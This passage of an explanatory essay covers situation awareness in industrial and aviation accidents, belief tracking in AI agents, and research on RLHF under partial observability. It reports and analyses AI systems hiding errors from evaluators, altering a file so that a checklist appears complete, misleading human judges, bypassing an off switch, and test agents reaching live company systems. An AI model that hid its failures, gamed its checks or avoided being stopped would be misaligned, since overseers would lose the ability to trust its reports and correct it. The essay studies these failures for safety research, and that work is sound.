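The gauge measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a cylinder. Once liquid covered the whole cylinder, the push depended only on the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell while the tower filled. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, and the falling reading seemed to confirm this. He thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the gauge's range, so it seemed right to keep filling and heating the tower with the outlet closed.

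The operator could have estimated the true level from the flow of liquid into the tower. At about 10:10, the tower was receiving 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour. Each foot of the tower holds about 910 gallons, so the level was rising by about 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 9:51, it would have reached about 68 feet by 11:16, almost exactly what the CSB later calculated. Another faulty instrument showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even allowing for that outflow, the level would have been rising by about 31 feet an hour. The CSB criticised the control-room display for not making the imbalance clear.

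The alarms were little help. One had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the morning, so it could not warn of any further change. Nobody noticed that a separate backup alarm never sounded. When the pressure in the tower rose, the crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier restarts. At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled out of the top and the pressure jumped. Because the alarm on the drum that collected the overflow was silent, the operator concluded that trapped gas had caused the jump. At 1:20 p.m., a cloud of vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring at least 170.

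### Air France 447

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 needed to know this *angle of attack* on the night of 1 June 2009, when their Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the A330 does not display this angle directly. Pilots normally rely on airspeed instead, because an aircraft that slows down in level flight needs a steeper angle to stay up.

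The Air France 447 accident began with a brief instrument fault. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, as saying that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the two copilots recognised that they had lost reliable airspeed data but did not carry out the checklist for that failure, which would have given them a safe combination of pitch and engine power. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet.

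Air France 447's speed displays were working again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was close to a stall. The angle of attack is the angle between the direction the nose points and the direction the aircraft is moving. At the top of the climb, the nose was 16° above the horizon and the aircraft was moving level, so the angle was 16°. If an aircraft keeps its nose 15° up while falling along a path 25° below the horizon, the angle is 40°, but the pitch display still looks like a climb. During the descent, the angle was between 35° and 45°, and the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet a minute, according to AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012).

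A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, even though the stall had worsened. The aircraft's computers rejected angle-of-attack measurements whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning could be silent in an extreme stall as well as in normal flight. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose enough for the computers to accept the measurements again, and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended the stall.

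It is not known whether the copilots reasoned this way. They never mentioned the warning, which sounded more than 70 times. The BEA offered several explanations, including that brief warnings at the start could have seemed false, that the copilots may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, and that guidance bars on the display sometimes indicated a higher nose. Shaking may have contributed to the belief about speed. On the A330, shaking of this kind occurs only near a stall, but a pilot who did not know that could have taken it as a sign of either a stall or excessive speed. Raising the nose would have seemed right to a pilot who believed the aircraft was too fast or who followed the guidance bars, just as pulling back seemed right to the pilots who spiralled in the 1954 flight experiment.

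### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley proposed a way to classify mistakes like these. In her account, published in full in 1995, *situation awareness* has three levels:

1. Perceiving the relevant facts.
2. Understanding what they mean together.
3. Projecting what will happen next.

In 1996, Jones and Endsley applied this scheme to 143 incidents that aviation staff had reported to a confidential American safety system. About 76% of the errors they found were at the first level, 20% at the second and 3% at the third. In the largest group, about 35% of all errors, the information was available but the person did not observe it.

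Those counts don't necessarily mean that most pilots simply fail to look, because the first level also includes information that was missing or hard to detect. An error at that level can also hide errors at the later levels, since someone who never received a fact had no chance to misinterpret it. In addition, people wrote the reports themselves, and someone may more easily remember a reading she missed than a pattern she misunderstood.

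The three accidents are hard to fit into the scheme. At Three Mile Island, the operators read the pressurizer gauge correctly but misunderstood what it meant, which is a second-level error. At Texas City, the operator also read his gauge correctly, but it did not show the true liquid level. His error would therefore belong at the first level, even though he had not overlooked anything on the gauge. For Air France 447, nobody can tell whether the copilots failed to notice the warning or noticed it and did not believe it.

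### Hindsight and blame

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects to explaining accidents by a loss of situation awareness. An investigator knows the outcome and can pick out the few readings that mattered from hundreds that did not, but the crew did not know which ones would matter. Saying that the crew "lost awareness" only describes the difference between what the investigator knows now and what the crew knew then. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel added in 2004 that such terms replace one label with another and are hard to prove wrong. If the evidence that a crew lost awareness is that they crashed, the loss of awareness can't also explain the crash.

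Psychologists have good evidence that knowing an outcome distorts judgment. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the reported ending as more likely than the others did, and they mostly did not realise that knowing it had influenced them.

How people explain an accident also affects whom they blame. BP's final report stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), and EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that the company fired several employees. The CSB found that operators had probably been exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and that BP had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight. Supervisors had known that the level gauge was faulty and had put off the repair until after the restart. Operators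 had also departed from the written procedures in most of the previous 19 restarts.

Derivan similarly complains that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, named operator error as the fundamental cause and treated the manufacturer's mistakes as contributing factors. About a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision about the pumps, and all were convinced it was right, which strongly suggests that the cause was something they shared. Derivan is defending a decision that he also made, but the Walters memo supports him by confirming that the Davis-Besse crew had done what their training required. He also speculates that investigators deliberately avoided blaming the manufacturer, though he acknowledges that they discussed the faults in the training.

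Defenders of situation awareness reply that it can be measured before anyone knows the outcome. In Endsley's method, researchers stop a simulated flight at a random moment, blank the displays and ask the pilot questions such as how high the aircraft is and where other aircraft are. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2008 that awareness measured this way is distinct from performance and can help predict it. A low score does not necessarily mean the pilot is to blame, because the display may need to change.

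This addresses the circularity objection for simulator studies, but not for accidents, because nobody questioned the crew while they were happening. The method also depends on its designers knowing what to ask. Before 1977, a test of nuclear operators would probably have marked a crew down for expecting the water level to rise during a leak, because the people who wrote the training expected it to fall.

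It is fairer to judge a crew against what others did with similar information before they knew the outcome. Davis-Besse allows this comparison for the two main mistakes at Three Mile Island. Crews at both plants cut the emergency pumps, so that mistake is weak evidence about the individuals. But Derivan's crew at Davis-Besse recognised the open valve after about 20 minutes, so it was possible to identify the problem from the readings. This does not show that a typical crew would have done so, especially at full power and with so many alarms.

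Judging the manufacturer requires the same caution about hindsight. Anyone who reads the Kelly memo today knows which accident it might have prevented, while Walters didn't. Derivan points out that even Kelly never mentioned that the level had risen when everyone expected it to fall. But 16 months before the accident, Kelly's memo did warn about stopping the pumps, so that part of the case against the manufacturer does not depend on hindsight.

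## How well do present AI agents handle what they cannot see?

An AI agent built on a language model has to infer the state of its surroundings from text, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had to infer the state of the reactor from gauges and alarms. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word). An agent is a program that gives the model text, carries out the action the model writes, and adds the result to the text.

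### A situation kept as text

The text usually contains the agent's instructions, the user's request and a log of each action and its result, often with the model's own reasoning. It need not include any probabilities. If the log of a tiger game records sounds on the left, right and left again, the model has to work out again on every turn how likely the tiger is to be on the left.

A complete log contains everything needed to calculate the belief state. But Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that a language model responds to the log's wording as well as its evidence. Those three sounds support the same belief as a single sound on the left, but a language model receives a different text in each case and may choose a different action.

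Long logs also take a lot of computation to process and may not fit in the model's input, so many agents drop the oldest entries or replace them with a summary. An agent running the workshop with only the last five weeks of its log could not follow the eight-week repair plan. A summary can also omit details the agent needs to choose well. For example, "mostly heard on the left" could mean a lead of one or a lead of two, and opening the other door loses points on average with a lead of one but gains them with a lead of two.

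A summary can also record a guess as a fact. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. The agent notes that the service has failed, although the service may only be limiting how many requests it accepts. The agent then avoids the service, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the note. The seaweed farmers who did not track pod size had a similar problem.

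Xu and Fekri (2026), in *NeSyFS*, argue that redundant and irrelevant entries in an agent's history can mislead the model, whether the history is complete or summarised. Their agent keeps a network of short facts, such as which object is in which cupboard, and deletes any that new observations show to be out of date.

### Beliefs inside the network

A model might track probabilities internally even if none appear in the text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these probabilities in small networks, using artificial sequences whose hidden states they knew.

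One of their examples is a sequence that repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know where she is in the cycle. If she reads "01", the random digit must come next. If she reads "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The odds for the next digit are even in both cases, but the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A reader who remembered only the odds for the next digit couldn't tell the two cases apart.

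The test for beliefs has four steps:

1. Train a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, to predict the next symbol in the sequences.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct belief after each possible input.
3. Record the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, for each input.
4. Use linear regression to look for weighted sums of those numbers that reproduce the correct belief.

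For a process with three hidden states, each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used regression to recover this fractal from 64 numbers in the network's final layer. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle, so it doesn't produce the fractal from just any data.

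They also used a process that gives two random digits and then a third showing whether the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). They matched the distances between the next-digit odds much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions it did not need to predict the next digit.

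Each of these networks was trained on a single process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models do the same with a process that appears only in the prompt. They gave sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes to six openly available models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. The researchers designed 30 of the processes themselves, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Near the end of the sequences, regression recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

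Balcells and colleagues then replaced the model's activity pattern for the current belief with the pattern for another one during the last ten letters, and the model's prediction shifted to fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not bring the prediction closer to that target. This is better evidence than the regression alone, which could pick up information that the model never uses.

The result has some weaknesses. A belief determines the odds for the next letter, so the alteration may have worked only by changing those odds. Regression also did surprisingly well on letters from simplified processes with little or no memory, which suggests that part of the fit comes from the network storing the last few letters. And an agent in an unfamiliar setting rarely gets thousands of observations before it has to act.

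Ordinary language is a harder test because nobody has a list of its hidden variables. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed the model's internal activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. Each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. A small network then learnt from this text alone.

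The R² for this network was 0.49. A reading of its activity identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced and 12.5% for chance. A second network reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, although it had trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. It had learnt to recognise each direction but could not have learnt their order on the ring. Most of the first network's score therefore seems to come from recognising clues in the text, and only about 0.08 from having learnt how the hidden variable changes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar structures exist for the hidden variables of natural language, such as a passage's type of discourse.

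### Asking, guessing and sharing control

A model that predicts well may still fail to identify a fact it needs. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems with one missing fact and asked them to choose the question that would make the problem solvable. The best models did well on school mathematics but were right only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. Some models couldn't identify the missing fact even in problems they could solve when it was included.

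In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions at once. They often filled the gaps with assumptions, attempted a full answer too early, and then relied on that answer when later information should have changed it.

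An agent's surroundings can also change without the agent acting. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes telephone-support problems in which a simulated customer can change settings on a phone that the agent can't operate. The agent has to tell the customer what to do and find out what happened. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these problems. Within months, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7%.

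Given that improvement, the other two results, which also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. They show only that the models tested guessed too readily. The GPT-5 score is also limited because the model's developer reported it and it covers one kind of customer support.

### Three designs with an explicit belief

Some researchers have tried to improve agents by changing what the agents store. Three such designs are Belief-State Engine, Belief Memory, and Progress-Aware Belief Update, which Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *PABU*.

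| Design | What it stores | How it is updated | Gain over a plain history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-State Engine | A probability for every possible state | Bayes' rule, with the odds supplied in advance | Not measured |
| Belief Memory | Several possible conclusions about each fact, with a confidence score for each | Supporting evidence raises a score, and contrary evidence cuts it to 0.25 | Not measured |
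| PABU | The request, the current stage of the task, actions tried and available, and selected observations | At each step, the language model judges its progress and decides whether to keep the latest observation | Success on household tasks rose from 84.5% to 90.0% |

Only Belief-State Engine stores a belief state in the sense of POMDP theory. It gives the language model the probabilities but not the log. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested it on the tiger problem with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When GPT-4o had only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately in all 40 games and avoided the tiger in 32. Its results were the same when it kept a written description of its beliefs. With the engine's probabilities, it listened an average of 1.45 times per game and avoided the tiger in 38 games.

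GPT-4o was clearly using the engine's probabilities. When the researchers stopped the engine from learning from the sounds, the probabilities stayed at 50%, and GPT-4o was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a second run with the normal engine avoided the tiger in only 21 of 25 games. The average payoff in the main test was 3.1 with the engine and −12 without it, but the confidence intervals overlap. The paper claims that the engine's interval excludes zero, but its table gives the interval as −4.4 to 8.2.

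The engine did not clearly improve payoff in a simulated security task with 64 possible states. One possible reason is that the design tells the model to maximise the expected reward from its next action. This rule gives information no value, so even an accurate belief doesn't help much. In the tiger game, the rule still leads the player to listen when she is unsure, as it did on her last turn. In the security task, checking a computer subtracts 0.5 and waiting subtracts 0.1, so a model that followed the rule exactly would never check anything.

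The paper's abstract lists six comparison methods, but the researchers ran only two, and neither kept a plain log. The engine also needs someone to supply a correct model of the task. It alerts the operator if it receives an observation that is impossible under its model. The workshop manager's early failures after the change of steel were unlikely but not impossible, so they would not trigger an alert.

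Belief Memory doesn't need a complete list of states or their odds. If a conclusion has a confidence score p and new evidence supports it with strength e, the new score is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − e)

up to a maximum of 0.99. A score of 0.7 therefore rises to 0.85 after evidence of strength 0.5. The language model estimates the strength itself, and Liao and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that fits two explanations equally well would leave the odds between them unchanged. Here, any evidence that the model counts as support raises the score, so ten weak hints of strength 0.2 take it from 0.7 to about 0.97. A single contrary observation then cuts it to 0.25, however much support came before.

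Liao and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent succeeded in 59.9% of tasks. That fell to 51.8% when the researchers hid the scores but kept the alternative conclusions, and to 28.7% when they kept only the top conclusion for each fact. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the alternatives. The drop to 28.7% may overstate that benefit, because other memory systems that store single conclusions did better, and the best of them reached 54.0%.

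The lead over that system is also uncertain. The 59.9% came from a memory built from 1,500 past examples, the best of six sizes tested. Success was 53.3% with 2,000 examples and 58.7% with 3,000. The researchers built the memory from expert demonstrations before the test began, so the result mainly measures how well the agent used lessons from earlier tasks, and less how well it tracked hidden facts during a new one. The version without memory acted only on the current observation, so its result doesn't show how well an agent with a full log would have done.

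PABU is designed to keep only what the agent needs for its next steps. It doesn't store probabilities, so it can't record that a mug is probably in the sink but may be in the cupboard. To build PABU, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to label successful attempts with stages of progress and observations worth keeping, then trained other models on the labeled attempts.

In the main test, which covered eight environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks and the best earlier system completed 65.4%. The difference is 15.6 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative improvement of 23.9%. PABU did worse than that system at using weather and film databases. The two systems were also trained differently, so these scores can't isolate the effect of memory.

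A smaller experiment on household tasks, using a model of about 1 billion parameters, measured the effects of training and memory separately. With ordinary training and the full history, the model succeeded in 48.5% of tasks. Training it to choose actions that advanced the task raised success by 36 points, to 84.5%. Replacing the full history with PABU's shorter record raised it another 5.5 points, to 90.0%, and halved the amount of text the model had to read. A larger model might gain less from the shorter record, because it may be better at ignoring irrelevant entries in the full history.

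What an agent should keep in its log depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues found that a model playing the word-guessing game Wordle needed both its earlier guesses and the feedback on them. In the household tasks, it could often do without old observations but needed to know which actions it had tried. A fixed rule for shortening logs is therefore likely to discard something important in some tasks.

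### One model, two scores

A much larger difference appeared in September 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The puzzles in this benchmark are interactive and have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The lower score came with a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher one with a harness that has features OpenAI designed for managing past context.

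An agent's score can therefore be far below what its underlying model can achieve. The 37-point difference fits the idea that agents fail partly because of how their software handles the past. But the comparison was between two whole harnesses, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from context management, or which feature mattered. A cleaner test of memory would change only what the model remembers, keep the instructions, computing budget and available actions the same, and repeat the comparison several times. PABU's experiment isolates memory better, but uses a far smaller model.

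### Tests that reached live systems

An agent with better memory still can't tell a simulated computer from a real one if both return the same text. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had acted on the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. That month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation also acted on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

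METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the OpenAI agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. This suggests that they correctly believed they were in a scored test, but it does not settle whether they recognised that Hugging Face's systems were outside that test.

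## What does an AI learn from a judge who sees only part of its work?

An AI agent that sees everything relevant to its task can still learn the wrong behaviour if the person scoring it does not. For example, someone who gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs up may not have seen the web pages the program read before writing it. Training on her ratings favours whatever looks good to her, which may differ from what she wants.

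### Scoring what seems to have happened

The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A program called a *reward model* learns to give each output a score that predicts those choices, and the AI then learns by trial and error to produce outputs with high scores. The usual method assumes that people choose according to the true worth of each output:

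chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

G is the *return*, or total reward, and β measures how consistently people pick the better output. With β = 1, they choose an output whose return is higher by 2 about 88% of the time. Anyone who knows these probabilities can calculate the differences in return.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. Suppose she reads the log of an AI that installs software. Different events can leave the same log, so she gives each possible series of events a probability and scores the log by their average return, weighted by those probabilities. Lang and colleagues showed that if the same events always leave the same log, RLHF trains the AI to maximise this *believed return*, even with unlimited comparisons. Different events that leave the same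 log get the same score, much as a learner gives one value to two rooms it can't tell apart.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure −4, and making no attempt 0. The AI can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user discovers it later. The log is blank both when the AI hides a failure and when it makes no attempt. An evaluator who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI hid a failure, so she scores the blank log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2.

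| Plan | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any error | 3 | 3 |
| Try, and hide any error | 2 | 4.4 |
| Make no attempt | 0 | −1.2 |

Training therefore teaches the AI to hide its errors, although that plan is worse. (The numbers are illustrative, but the structure comes from one of Lang and colleagues' examples.)

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. In the example, the plan that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 2.4, and the plan that shows them has none. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, relative to a reference policy:

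- *Deceptive inflation*: the average overestimation error is higher, and so is the believed return.
- *Overjustification*: the average underestimation error is lower, but so is the true return.

Hiding errors counts as deceptive inflation even if the AI doesn't intend anything. Overjustification is like a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked. Her adviser is better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

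The main theorem compares a policy that is best by believed return with one that is best by true return. If neither is best by the other measure, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof rests on an equation that holds for every policy:

believed return − true return = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

RLHF selects a policy with a higher believed return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the difference between believed and true return is larger for the selected policy. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

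The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it classifies the failures of RLHF but doesn't predict how often they occur or how much harm they do. A policy can also look better than it is and still be the best available, as Lang and colleagues show with examples.

A more suspicious evaluator would help in the installation example. If she believed that more than two-thirds of blank logs came from hidden failures, showing errors would score higher than hiding them. But if the installation succeeds only one time in five, the best plan is not to try.

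| Plan | True return | Believed return, 20% suspicion | Believed return, 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no attempt | 0 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Try, and show any error | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Try, and hide any error | −2.8 | 1.0 | −1.8 |

No level of suspicion in the evaluator makes the best plan score highest. The AI learns to hide errors from a trusting evaluator, while a suspicious one teaches it overjustification, in which it attempts an installation that will probably fail just to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

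Sometimes no feedback from an evaluator who sees only part of an AI's work can make the right action the AI's first choice. Suppose an AI can repair a fault properly, cover it up or leave it alone. A proper repair works 95% of the time, and otherwise the fault stays visible. A cover-up always hides the fault and looks exactly like a successful repair. If the evaluator prefers outcomes with no visible fault, the AI learns to cover faults up, because that hides them every time. If she prefers visible faults, it learns to leave them alone.

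All this assumes that her beliefs stay the same while the AI's policy changes. If she knew the exact policy and reasoned by Bayes' rule, she would know that a blank log from an AI that always tries and hides its errors means it has failed. She would score that log at −6, and the believed return would match the true one. Lang and colleagues proved this in general but regard such an evaluator as unrealistic.

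### When her beliefs are known

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed after seeing each log could try to correct for those beliefs. The evaluator's choices would then reveal the average return she expects from each log, but not always the return of each series of events that could have produced it.

Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages, and the judge thinks the two cases equally likely. The AI can infer from her choices that a successful installation is worth 10 on average. Its true value is 10 in both cases, but values of 30 with suppression and −10 without it would fit her choices equally well. An AI trained on those values would suppress errors. More comparisons can't rule out the wrong values, because she would make exactly the same choices under either set.

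Let B be the table of her beliefs, which turns the return of every series of events into an expected return for every log. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of changes in the returns that leave all the expected returns unchanged and that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. The feedback determines the true returns (up to a constant, which doesn't affect decisions) only if no such change exists.

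The requirement about individual states can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a silent success and no attempt both leave a blank log, the judge thinks them equally likely, and her choices imply that she values a blank log at 5. If we can infer from other logs that making no attempt is worth 0, a silent success must be worth 10, because the value of the blank log is the average of the two.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck because, according to their theory, the feedback was not enough to determine the answer. The evaluator was also simulated, with beliefs they had specified, so the experiment checks the mathematics but gives no evidence about people. In another of their examples, returns that fit all the feedback lead to a worse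 policy than ordinary RLHF does.

### A helpful assistant that hides information

An AI trained by RLHF may hide errors because it learns from a person's mistaken scores. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that shares the person's goals might also hide information. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what she values. In the paper's version, either of them may see only part of the state.

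The assistant often shares information. Suppose it installs software that has a 50% chance of working, and the person must then decide whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which earns 0. With a log, she can run the experiment only when the software works, which earns 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns on logging and reveals its errors.

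Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with observation if another action would have the same effects and rewards but give the person more information. They found three reasons why a helpful assistant might interfere.

An assistant may hide information from a person because it knows something that it has no other way to tell her. Suppose a list shows three available versions of a program, only one of which works with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can only remove entries from the list. If it removes the two that don't work, her chance of choosing correctly rises from one in three to certainty, even if she doesn't know that it edited the list. If she knows its policy, she learns more from the short list than from the full one, because she can infer that the missing versions don't work. Emmons and colleagues proved that when interference is judged by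 the assistant's whole policy in this way, at least one optimal pair of policies for the assistant and the person involves no interference. The assistant also doesn't need to remove entries if it can tell her which version works.

The assistant may also want to learn what she prefers. Suppose it will later have to choose between a machine with a graphics processor and one without, but doesn't know which she strongly prefers. She is now choosing between two machines without graphics processors. If the assistant makes one machine appear to have a graphics processor, her choice reveals her preference. It would have no reason to do this if she could tell it what she wanted.

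Finally, less information may help her choose better on average. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. If her choices follow the formula for RLHF with β = 1, she gets about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. This is because she sometimes learns from the manual that the difference is only 1, and under the formula she makes more mistakes when the difference is small. The gain is tiny and depends on that model of human error, though people may well have better reasons to prefer a summary.

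These results make it harder to judge an assistant by whether it withholds information, since a helpful one may sometimes do so. They don't show that interference is usually helpful. Messages remove the first reason for interfering only if the person can understand them and they take none of her time. Emmons and colleagues doubt that both conditions will always hold in practice.

### An assistant that acts without asking

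An AI that shares a person's goals may also avoid giving her the chance to stop it. In the original 2017 *off-switch game*, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The person knows everything the AI knows and also knows what she wants, so the AI loses nothing by waiting.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the AI has some information that the person lacks. In the smallest example, the person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

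| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, she should stop it on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and let it continue on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The pair then earns (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the pair earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. That is the best they can do, so the AI bypasses the off switch half the time, even though they want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

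The AI could always wait if it could first tell her which code it had. She would then allow only the two good combinations, and the pair would earn 2. In general, the AI can always wait if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows.

Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the AI wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with a version that has three operating systems:

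| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait, and the pair earns 1. If she sees the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking and wait only with code B. She can then infer that the code is B whenever the AI asks, so she stops it only on version 1.0. This avoids the loss of 5, and the pair earns 4/3. A limited increase in what the AI can tell her may also make it wait less.

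In these games, acting without asking helps the person because the AI shares her goals exactly. Nobody can be sure of that in practice, and an off switch matters most when the goals differ. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision and that both sides know the rules of the game. The results show that giving an AI the right goals isn't enough to make it always defer, but because of these assumptions they don't predict how often a real system would avoid its off switch.

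### Evidence from trained models

Several experiments have produced behaviour like that which Lang and colleagues describe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts one from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported that a language model changed a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete.

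*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concerns people with limited time or skill to check answers and programs. After training on an imperfect reward, models became better at persuading these people that wrong work was right. The researchers also trained a model on a nearly ideal reward, given only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. People's approval of wrong work then rose much less. They were often unsure about answers to questions because the explanations were unconvincing, and their confidence about programs became more accurate. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem. The better reward is available only for tasks where someone can already check the result.

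The judge may itself be an AI. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a model judges an agent's work on a computer from only the instruction and the final screenshot, so it could miss a file the agent deleted before reaching the right screen. The training method adjusts the reward for the judge's error rates.

A simple correction for the judge's error rates works only while those rates stay the same, and training rewards the agent for changing them. Suppose the judge passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If each pass counts as 1.14 and each rejection as −0.29, successes average 1 and failures average 0, as they should. But an agent that finds a kind of failure the judge always passes will get 1.14 every time, more than the average for real success.

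### What can anyone know about an evaluator's beliefs?

Lang and colleagues concede that their formula doesn't describe people's choices exactly. They consider the assumption optimistic, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem also holds for any probabilities the evaluator might assign, even unreasonable ones. People who overlook what they are not shown, as many of Enke's participants did, would hardly suspect a blank log, which makes hiding errors more rewarding.

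The proposed correction depends much more on knowing the judge's beliefs. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible series of events in a long task.

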